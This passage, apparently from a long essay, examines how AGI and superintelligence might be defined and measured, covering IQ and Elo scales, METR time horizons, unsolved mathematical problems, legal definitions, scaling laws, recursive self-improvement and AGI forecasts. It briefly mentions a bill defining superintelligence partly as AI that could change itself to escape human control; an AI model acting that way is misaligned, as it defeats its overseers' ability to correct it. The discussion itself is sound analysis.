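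Ordinary adults can do four of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing accurate short biographies, and learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours. Two need experts: writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The last four would be hard even for the most accomplished people: writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar, making Nobel-level discoveries, and translating mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Developers may tailor the system to each task at modest cost, but they can't use ten completely separate systems. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks so that the result wouldn't depend on progress in robotics.

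To win, an AI must complete at least two of the last four tasks, because the first six aren't enough. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. This is a fair objection to using the bet as a definition, since hardly anyone could both write a prize-winning novel and make a Nobel-level discovery, and people who can do neither are still generally intelligent. Passing would be good evidence of breadth, but failing would show little about whether a machine is as capable as an ordinary person.

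The tasks are also hard to score. On the day of the launch, Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. Within days, Business Today reported that he credited Astra with meeting one or two. The video game task shows why the count is unclear. Astra learned a set of unfamiliar games very well, but they were simple and turn-based, and the bet requires "almost any" game. The panel of judges could settle this for the bet, but another panel might decide differently.

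Hawkins would also ask how much the system has to decide for itself in tasks like these. He suggests giving a system a job manual whose rules sometimes conflict and an inbox of documents to process. In the easiest version, the tester explains where the conflicts are and what to do about them. In the hardest, the system has to notice the conflicts itself and realise that some cases need to go to a manager. A model that passes only the easiest version can follow instructions but can't yet do the job, even though both versions use the same documents.

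### Whether AGI arrived years ago

Some people think the September announcements were late. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were already AGI, because they could handle many topics, languages and kinds of task, including some nobody had trained them for. They compared these models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

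Agüera y Arcas gave Musser a reason why this could happen so suddenly. Language models learn to predict the next word, and he thinks that doing this well requires so much knowledge of the world that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it can do the other tasks too. By contrast, a person who loses the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage may still play chess or compose music. If he is right, a test of language could reveal much more about a machine than about a person. But the zeros for memory storage and the failure to do laundry suggest that mastering language doesn't give a machine every other ability.

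Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, and three co-authors made a newer version of the case in *Nature* in February 2026. They argue that general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth, but not perfection, expertise in everything or a humanlike way of thinking, since no person meets all those conditions either. We judge other people to be generally intelligent from what they say and do, and Chen and his co-authors think current language models qualify by the same standard.

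Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026), in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that this confuses success on particular tasks with intelligence and weakens the historical meaning of AGI. They also describe economic definitions as a later redefinition, but Gubrud's 1997 definition, the earliest known, was already about replacing people in industrial and military work.

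Their point about particular tasks is stronger. A person's test results are evidence about untested abilities because human abilities are correlated. The correlations among language models' test scores support a similar inference, but only from one written test to another, not from written tests to other abilities.

Others disagree with Chen about what intelligence consists of. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than today's models and would learn better from much less text. Goertzel tried Astra and found that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. That is a high standard, since most people can't do everything Goertzel can.

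Aguilera Briones predicted disagreement of this kind. He calls task performance, test profiles and skill acquisition "three quantities" rather than three estimates of one, and in his comparison the claim that AGI had arrived held only under a performance definition. He rates performance definitions low on generality because whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks. He seems to separate the three quantities slightly too sharply, since scores on such varied benchmarks wouldn't rise together as strongly as they do if the quantities were unrelated.

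His comparison would also give a different result for Astra. The evidence from skill acquisition was weak when he wrote, since the best entry in ARC Prize's 2025 competition had solved only 24 per cent of its puzzles. It is now some of the strongest evidence for the claim, although ARC Prize declines to call Astra AGI. The economic definitions still lack data on whether such systems replace workers. Researchers could test Astra on the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' psychological profile without first agreeing on a definition.

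## Whether superintelligence can be measured

Most tests of AGI use people as the standard, but superintelligence is by definition beyond the best people. Bostrom defines it as "much smarter" than the best human brains. Such tests can show that a system at least matches the best people, but not how far it exceeds them, just as a thermometer marked up to 100 degrees can't show whether an oven is at 110 or 1,000.

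### Scales that end with the best person

An IQ score is really a rank among people of the same age, which psychologists convert into z, the number of standard deviations above or below the average on a bell curve. The score is then

IQ = 100 + 15z

Someone who does better than about 98 per cent of people has a z-score of 2 and an IQ of 130. The highest scorer among about 8.2 billion people would have a z-score of about 6.3 and an IQ of about 195.

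| IQ | z | How rare |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 195 | 6.3 | 1 in 8 billion |
| 200 | 6.7 | 1 in 77 billion |
| 1,000 | 60 | 1 in 10^784 |

Only one or two of the roughly 117 billion people who have ever lived would have an IQ of 200. An IQ of 1,000 would mean ranking first among 10^784 people, but the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so the score would not measure anything real. Bostrom similarly wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that if we somehow learned that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do.

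Real IQ tests reach their limit much sooner. The fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale goes up to 160, but its publisher based the norms on 2,200 people. That sample probably included nobody at that level, so the top of the scale is already an extrapolation.

DeepMind's scales also cannot measure how far a system surpasses all humans. Morris and colleagues' highest level, "Superhuman", means outperforming 100 per cent of humans. They give the chess program Stockfish as an example, but a program that beat Stockfish in every game would be at the same level. Burnell and colleagues use percentiles, which stop at 100.

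Even that top level is hard to confirm by sampling. If a machine beats all 1,000 people in a random sample, up to about 0.3 per cent of people, or some 25 million worldwide, could still be better than it. Testers have to find the best people at each task, as IBM did when it matched Deep Blue against the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov.

A tester could still find out whether a machine has overtaken people by testing it against the champions in one field after another. But the tester couldn't say how far ahead of them the machine was, or which of two such machines was more intelligent.

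### Ratings without a top

Chess players have a scale that doesn't stop at the best human. The physicist Arpad Elo designed it to compare players with each other rather than with a population. If two players have ratings A and B, the first player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half, is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A player rated 800 points below an opponent should therefore score 1/101, or about 1 per cent. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, and the best programs are rated around 3,600 on computer lists. The two sets of ratings aren't strictly comparable, because programs now play almost entirely against each other. But a program that scores 99 per cent against today's best would still get a higher rating, and its successor could get a higher one still.

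Chess may have a ceiling, since nobody can improve on perfect play. Top programs draw so often from the normal starting position that computer tournament organisers make them start from positions that favour one side.

Elo ratings also assume that strength is a single quantity, which can be false even within one game. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any professional. Their program eventually won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet human amateurs could beat it easily. KataGo beats those amateurs, so no three ratings can describe all three results.

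The more serious limit is that a chess rating measures only skill at chess. Websites such as LMArena apply similar ratings to general conversation by showing users answers from two models and asking which is better. These ratings cover far more than one game, but they rely on users to judge the answers. A user who cannot follow either of two proofs will vote for the one that looks more convincing.

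Epoch's index works much like Elo, with benchmarks in place of opponents. It also has no maximum score, but it needs benchmarks on which the best models still get some questions wrong. If a model answered every question correctly, the formula's best fit would be an infinite capability score, so Epoch could only say that the model's capability was beyond what the hardest benchmark could measure.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki suggested that companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text and involves neither people nor rival players. Companies first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of writing. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one tenth each time, its perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten tokens. A lower perplexity means better predictions.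 OpenAI published its own figures, partly as a basis for shared safety standards.

People already score far worse than language models on perplexity. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even a small language model of the time predicted the next token better than people do. Nobody thought such a model was superintelligent, so a superhuman perplexity score can't be enough to establish superintelligence.

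In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the proposal but raises two objections. Scores depend on how a company divides text into tokens and which text it uses, so models from rival companies are hard to compare. Perplexity also leaves out everything a model learns after the first stage of training. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same perplexity, though they came out almost three years apart. Yet even the older GPT-5 had more than twice GPT-4's total on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities. Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the graph. People can therefore see from falling perplexity that something is improving without knowing what the next model will be able to do.

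### How long the work would take a person

METR has tried to make its scale more practical by using working time as the unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR timed experts on software and research tasks, had models attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes.

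The definition sets no limit at human ability. A task could take an expert a day, a year or a whole career, and an hour is the same unit at every point on the scale. The times are difficult to find, however. METR normally uses the average time of the people who succeeded. If nobody succeeds, someone has to estimate how long a person would have taken.

Measurements on long tasks already depend heavily on such estimates. In January METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them. In March METR (2026) described the suite as having about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. If a model succeeds at nearly everything in the suite, its success curve crosses 50 per cent beyond the data, and small changes in the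 curve move that point a long way.

In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. The title of its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), indicates that measurement is still a problem. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

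At that rate the horizon would pass a working year in about 20 months and a forty-year career in a little over three years. METR couldn't keep up by timing people, because the horizon would grow tenfold while one expert spent a year on a single task. METR could time teams on longer tasks, but the scale would then compare a machine with an organisation, and the result would depend on how well the organisation was run.

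*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, which supports METR's claim about the trend. The horizons themselves were less robust, and would move by a factor of 2.3 if METR's times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another. METR might also have used more skilled people for harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test whether this distorts the trend.

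People fail at long tasks too, so a model's horizon could instead be defined as the task length at which people start to do better than the model. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses this definition. Its figure, about 840,000 years, is so large because human success in METR's data also falls as tasks get longer. When the human and model success curves run close together, they may cross only at an extreme length, or not at all. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's testers on the longest tasks, the horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 would be 35.9 minutes. Because the result depends so heavily on the testers' motivation, this method can't yet measure ability above human level.

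Many important tasks also have no automatic check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are good tests of today's models because the staff can recognise bad work, but they would be poor tests of a superintelligence. If it judged arguments better than the scorers did, it would sometimes disagree with them and lose marks.

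Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the scale already misleads people about ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use their models internally, and finds that the models manage much shorter tasks there because real work is messier. His comparison suggests it is risky to assume that a model with a one-week horizon could replace somebody for a week, though it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks badly.

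### Problems that nobody has solved

Tests that use unsolved problems with checkable answers don't require data on how long people take to solve them. If a machine correctly proves something that mathematicians have tried to prove for decades, it has done something no person had managed, and nobody has to decide what percentile that represents.

Erdős problems are a natural source of unsolved problems. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand questions, some easy and some extremely hard, and offered cash prizes for many of them. A website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom records which are still open. Epoch has also collected unsolved problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems, choosing ones for which a computer program can check a proposed answer.

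A problem listed as unsolved isn't necessarily hard. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom explained that he had listed them as open only because he didn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found papers that already contained one. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, but it hadn't produced new mathematics. Other Erdős problems may have stayed open because few people tried them. The number of problems solved therefore can't serve as a scale unless we also know how hard each one was, and the usual evidence of difficulty is how many good mathematicians have tried and failed.

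A narrow program can also solve an open problem that no mathematician could. In 2016 Marijn Heule and two colleagues used a supercomputer to settle whether one can colour all the whole numbers red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² have the same colour. It is possible up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The software, which could do little else, produced a 200-terabyte proof, too long for any person to read.

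Two major claims of 2026 concern problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. OpenAI has proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. According to thezvi, in *AI #196*, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic then reportedly used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

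A Lean check is strong evidence that each step follows from the one before. People still have to confirm that the opening lines state the Riemann hypothesis correctly and that the proof doesn't assume anything it shouldn't. The Clay Institute also requires publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians, so neither claim can win the prize before the autumn of 2028. For now, both claims are announcements by the companies that built the models, though they have more support than most such announcements.

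If both proofs hold up, they will be the best evidence so far that AI can do intellectual work beyond what the best people can do. The Riemann proof would still be a joint result, so measuring Claude's share would require knowing what Alpöge contributed. Neither proof would be evidence of general wisdom or social skills, which Bostrom's 1998 definition includes. There is no list of famous unsolved problems for testing those abilities, and no program can check the answers.

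### Faster, more numerous or better

Superintelligence is hard to measure partly because a mind could be superhuman in different ways. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it would finish a working year of 2,000 hours in 12 minutes. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter. Bostrom compares this with the gap between people and other animals, such as chimpanzees, which could not learn calculus even in a thousand years.

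In 1998 Nick Bostrom did not count the scientific community as a superintelligence, because it does worse than a single human brain at many things. His later category of collective superintelligence includes groups, but only if they are far better than today's groups at almost everything.

| Scale | Speed | Collective | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile among people | Only in timed tests | No | Up to the best person |
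| Elo rating | In timed games | If teams can play | In one game |
| Perplexity | No | No | Only at predicting text |
| METR's time horizon | No | Partly, through the size of the job | Up to what people can finish |
| Unsolved problems | Not separately | Not separately | Not separately |

Speed is the easiest to measure. It can be expressed as the time a person takes to do a piece of work divided by the time a machine takes to do it to the same standard, a ratio that can rise without limit. METR's time horizon is based only on the human's time, so it is not such a ratio, though it is easily mistaken for one. A model that takes a month to do a task that takes a person eight hours can have the same horizon as a model that does it in a minute.

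Collective ability could be measured in person-years, the unit managers use for large projects, but it is unreliable. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system, observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because the newcomers need training and have to coordinate with everyone else. A thousand copies of a model can translate a thousand times as much text as one copy, but may be hardly better at proving a theorem.

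Most people mean quality when they talk about superintelligence, and it is the hardest kind to isolate. A correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come from one brilliant idea or from a million mediocre attempts and a reliable checker. Testers could separate these by giving the weaker system a thousand times as long, or a thousand copies. If it then solves the same problems, the stronger system's advantage was speed or numbers. If it stops improving however much time it gets, the advantage was quality, at least on those problems. This test wouldn't produce a single score, but it would let researchers study the distinction experimentally, without human participants.

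For some purposes the distinction hardly matters. Bostrom argues that any of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the other two, and a company that loses all its customers to a competitor is harmed just as much if that competitor is only faster.

### More than one dimension

In "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" (2017), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued that the search for a scale to measure superintelligence is misguided. He thinks intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which most people couldn't, and a pocket calculator is far better than anyone at arithmetic. In his view, different minds are good at different things and can't be ranked in a single order with superintelligence above people.

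The premise is well supported. METR (2026) reports that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software work. At that ratio, a model with a 16-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 10 to 24 minutes when operating a computer by sight.

One thing can be better than another in every dimension at once, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Health also has many dimensions, but we don't need to weigh them against each other to see that a marathon runner with no illnesses is healthier than someone with heart disease, diabetes and a broken leg. Bostrom's definition requires superiority in practically every field, so a machine that met it would be more intelligent than people however one weighted the fields. The definition covers only the fields in which people do intellectual work, so Leike and Hutter's proof that no agent can be best in every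 computable environment doesn't rule out such a machine.

Kelly's argument does count against comparisons between machines. Suppose two systems are compared on ten unrelated abilities. The chance that one of them leads on all ten is about 1 in 500. The chance would be higher if the abilities tend to improve together, but many pairs would still have no clear order without an agreed way to weight the abilities. It may therefore be possible to establish that two machines are both superintelligent even if there is no fact about which is more intelligent.

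### Superintelligence in law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The US government's official meaning of "Super Intelligence" now includes spam filters. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, notes that the order rebrands AI with an existing term of art.

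The executive order, whose full text Hindustan Times printed, gives "Super Intelligence" the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in an existing federal statute. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* sets out that definition, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. So it includes a spam filter that predicts which messages are junk and a satnav that recommends a route. The definition is clear enough for lawyers to use, but it requires no particular level of ability. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that the order changes the government's vocabulary but not the technologies the law covers.

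The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition for Congress to enact, one that reflects the abilities of today's most advanced systems. The order describes these abilities with phrases such as amplifying "human ingenuity" and suggests no test. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order doesn't say whether the proposal will be public, and no definition seems to have come out by early December.

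Only Congress can change the statute, whatever the adviser proposes. Democrats will control both houses from January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so a definition from the Trump White House may not become law. Trump has also announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what listed companies tell investors, will make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that neither the commission nor the White House immediately gave details. *Can Trump force Americans to call AI ‘super intelligence’?*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, argues that forcing companies to use the term would raise serious constitutional problems. The requirement could also mislead investors, since a company that sold route-planning software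 would have to describe it with a word that most people reserve for a machine more intelligent than Einstein.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. It describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. This definition is close to Bostrom's and just as hard to test.

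A Senate bill introduced in September 2025 by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sets a much lower standard of ability for superintelligence than the Statement does. The bill would stop companies from deploying advanced AI that they hadn't submitted to a federal testing programme. It defines artificial superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed people in most areas, a requirement closer to most definitions of AGI. The system must also be able to work alone for long periods and potentially to change itself in ways that escape human control.

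A ban on superintelligence needs only a threshold, not a scale above human level. Timing is a bigger problem. A regulator can't compare a machine with all humans until somebody has built it, and by then the ban has failed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt, avoided this problem in a draft treaty of November 2025 that limits computation instead of capability. The treaty would prohibit anyone from training a model with more than 10^24 operations. Inspectors could count chips and estimate the total before training finished.

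The limit is about a twentieth of the computation Epoch estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which nobody calls superintelligent. The treaty would therefore forbid many harmless systems to stay well clear of a dangerous one. Because better training methods can produce more capable systems with the same number of operations, the draft would also restrict research into such methods, which governments would find much harder to inspect than a building full of chips.

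## Whether claims about AGI and ASI can be proved wrong

A treaty that limits computation makes sense only if more computation leads to more dangerous machines. That is a prediction that no definition of superintelligence implies, so Popper's standard applies to it. Much of the public argument about AGI and ASI depends on three predictions: that more computing power and data will keep broadening what AI can do, that AI able to do AI research will speed up its own improvement, and that AGI will arrive by a given date.

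### More computing power and data

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls smoothly as developers train it with more computing power. They estimated that ten times the computing power lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. OpenAI later tested this kind of claim on GPT-4. Soon after training began, its engineers predicted the finished model's loss very closely from smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

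The popular claim is about breadth, though, and researchers can't tell from a lower loss which new tasks a model can do. To test the claim, they could fix a varied list of tasks in advance and train a series of models, each with ten times the computation of the last, without training material aimed at those tasks. If two or three models in a row could do no more of the tasks than the model before them, and many tasks remained, the claim would be false for that training method. Companies have little reason to run this experiment on their largest models, because they want those models to do well on whatever people will test.

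A 2022 contest offered prizes for counterexamples, meaning tasks at which larger models do worse. One of the eleven winning tasks asked models to end a famous saying with a different word, and larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending. Google researchers then tried the tasks on a model trained with five times as much computation as any in the contest, and performance still declined steadily on only four of them. So the claim is false if it means that every ability improves with every increase in scale, but most of the known exceptions were temporary.

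Marcus argues that scaling laws are only "empirical observations, like Moore's Law", which stopped holding. As evidence, R&D World reports, he says that Meta's Llama 4 "fell off the curve" and that GPT-5 was "just okay". He is right that a trend without a theory behind it could stop at any time, but neither model is a good test of whether this one has. Epoch estimated that GPT-5 used less training computation than the earlier GPT-4.5, so a modest improvement wouldn't show that extra computation had stopped helping. Llama 4 may just have been badly made.

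### When improvement speeds itself up

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion left out whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) turns this question into a condition that researchers could measure. The paper starts with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level of performance. By one measure, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

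As efficiency rises, researchers use up the easier ideas, so further gains need more work. But the same chips also produce a more capable AI, which can do more of that work. Progress speeds up by itself only if the AI's added capability more than makes up for the added difficulty.

Suppose efficiency has just risen by 1 per cent. To keep growing at the same percentage rate, researchers must now add 1 per cent more efficiency each month than they did before. Building on past discoveries lets them add 0.4 per cent more. If the better AI contributes another 0.9 per cent, the total is 1.3 per cent and growth speeds up. If it contributes only 0.3 per cent, the total is 0.7 per cent and growth slows down. The general condition is

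effect of past discoveries + effect of better AI > 1

where each effect is the percentage rise in monthly gains that follows from a 1 per cent rise in efficiency. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the first effect alone is well below 1, and firms have needed ever more research to keep growth steady.

Cunningham and colleagues call the result "self-sustaining acceleration" if progress speeds up without any growth in staff or chips. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for ability that becomes infinite in a finite time. For example, if ability first doubled in a year and each later doubling took 80 per cent as long as the one before, it would double infinitely many times within five years. No physical machine could do that, so the serious version of the hypothesis is that progress accelerates for a while before reaching a limit. Automating all research wouldn't guarantee even this,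 because the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than the machines improved.

Epoch's index allows a rough check of the condition. Efficiency has tripled each year, and research effort has roughly tripled too. For progress to sustain itself, tripling efficiency would have to make AI good enough to triple research effort. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index, so each point must raise research effort by roughly 15 per cent.

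Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain in productivity has been about 9 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, which would make the actual gain per point lower still. But an average can hide a recent rise, and they expect the gain per point to be increasing.

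Newer figures are higher. In an informal Slack poll by METR in the autumn, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If research effort had really doubled, the 15 per cent threshold would require the new model to be no more than five points above the old one.

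That condition is very uncertain. METR (2026) had itself criticised an earlier Anthropic survey of this kind for its sample size and the way it framed the questions. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast also doesn't get 12 times as many chips to test it on. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing power for experiments and other work outside final training runs.

Acceleration could also be real but brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes that take 50 hours each, and AI can speed up only one. Making that process ten times faster would cut the total from 100 hours to 55, but even if it took no time at all, the total would still be 50. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of brief acceleration a growth spurt. They also think AI may accelerate in tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, without accelerating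 in messier work. Acceleration limited to those tasks would bring AGI closer only under definitions that give them a lot of weight.

The hypothesis would be weakened if AI did most of a company's research but progress did not speed up, after allowing for extra chips and staff. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that more AI participation in research is not enough to confirm it. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires the gains to continue across a sequence of systems, each of which helps produce the next.

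### Anthropic's doubling test

Anthropic's safety policy contains a numerical test of this sort, which Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The company crosses the threshold if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would make in two at a baseline pace. It compares its pace with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration. Doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough by itself.

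A company can fall short of this threshold, and Anthropic at first reported that it had. It concluded that Claude Opus 5 didn't cross the threshold, and in August it said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in a private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, though Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not yet been crossed.

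METR published a longer investigation on the same day, 5 November. It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

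Including expectations is sensible in a safety rule, because by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it is already over. But it makes the threshold less useful as a test of the hypothesis, since a company's forecast can't confirm a prediction about what will happen. Outsiders can't check the forecast either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

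Even a confirmed doubling would be consistent with either a growth spurt or the start of an explosion, which would require the pace to keep rising. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He adds that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. Still, the extrapolation will have failed if full recursive self-improvement has not happened by November 2027.

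Anthropic may also create a useful experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90. If AI is driving the acceleration, a three-month wait should slow progress noticeably, and METR's explanation would look doubtful if it didn't.

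### AGI by a given date

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. By 1985 they weren't, so he was wrong. If he had given no date, nobody could have shown that he was wrong, because machines might still have become capable later. A prediction with a date can be proved wrong, but only if people can tell whether the predicted event has happened.

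The forecasting website Metaculus deals with this by giving detailed criteria. It has two well-known questions about when somebody will announce a general AI system, and each requires a single system to meet all four of its criteria.

| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to catch it out |
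| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject |
| Mathematics or programming | Match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, having trained on fewer than ten SAT papers | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions |

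These criteria allow forecasts to be proved wrong, but they also make the date depend on odd details. The Loebner Prize contest last took place in 2019. A model trained on much of the web has probably read far more than ten SAT papers, so it could fail to qualify even with a perfect score. The second question may depend on robotics, which many definitions of AGI leave out. Forecasters have usually predicted a date for it several years later than for the first question.

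The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), uses a more demanding definition, under which AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Confirming this would require comparing a machine with professionals in hundreds of occupations, so forecasts using this definition are much harder to check than those on Metaculus.

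Forecasts can differ by decades when nearly the same question is worded differently. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median date was 2047. It asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the median was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Both questions were about what would be possible, not what employers would adopt, so slow adoption can't explain the 69-year gap.

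Aguilera Briones also reports that the researchers gave a 10 per cent chance of reaching the first milestone by 2027. If it isn't reached by the end of 2027, that will hardly count against their forecast. Reaching it wouldn't refute the forecast either, because events with a 10 per cent chance do happen. Forecasts like this can be tested in large numbers. If someone gives 10 per cent chances to a hundred unrelated events and forty of them occur, their judgement is poor.

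### Checking the forecasts

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is unusually easy to check because it describes events month by month. In the scenario, AI coders surpass the best human coders in March 2027 and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. In early 2026 the group behind it graded its predictions for 2025 and found that most of the qualitative ones were on schedule, but that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario had coding agents scoring 85 per cent on a standard programming benchmark by mid-2025, but the best real score was about 75 per cent.

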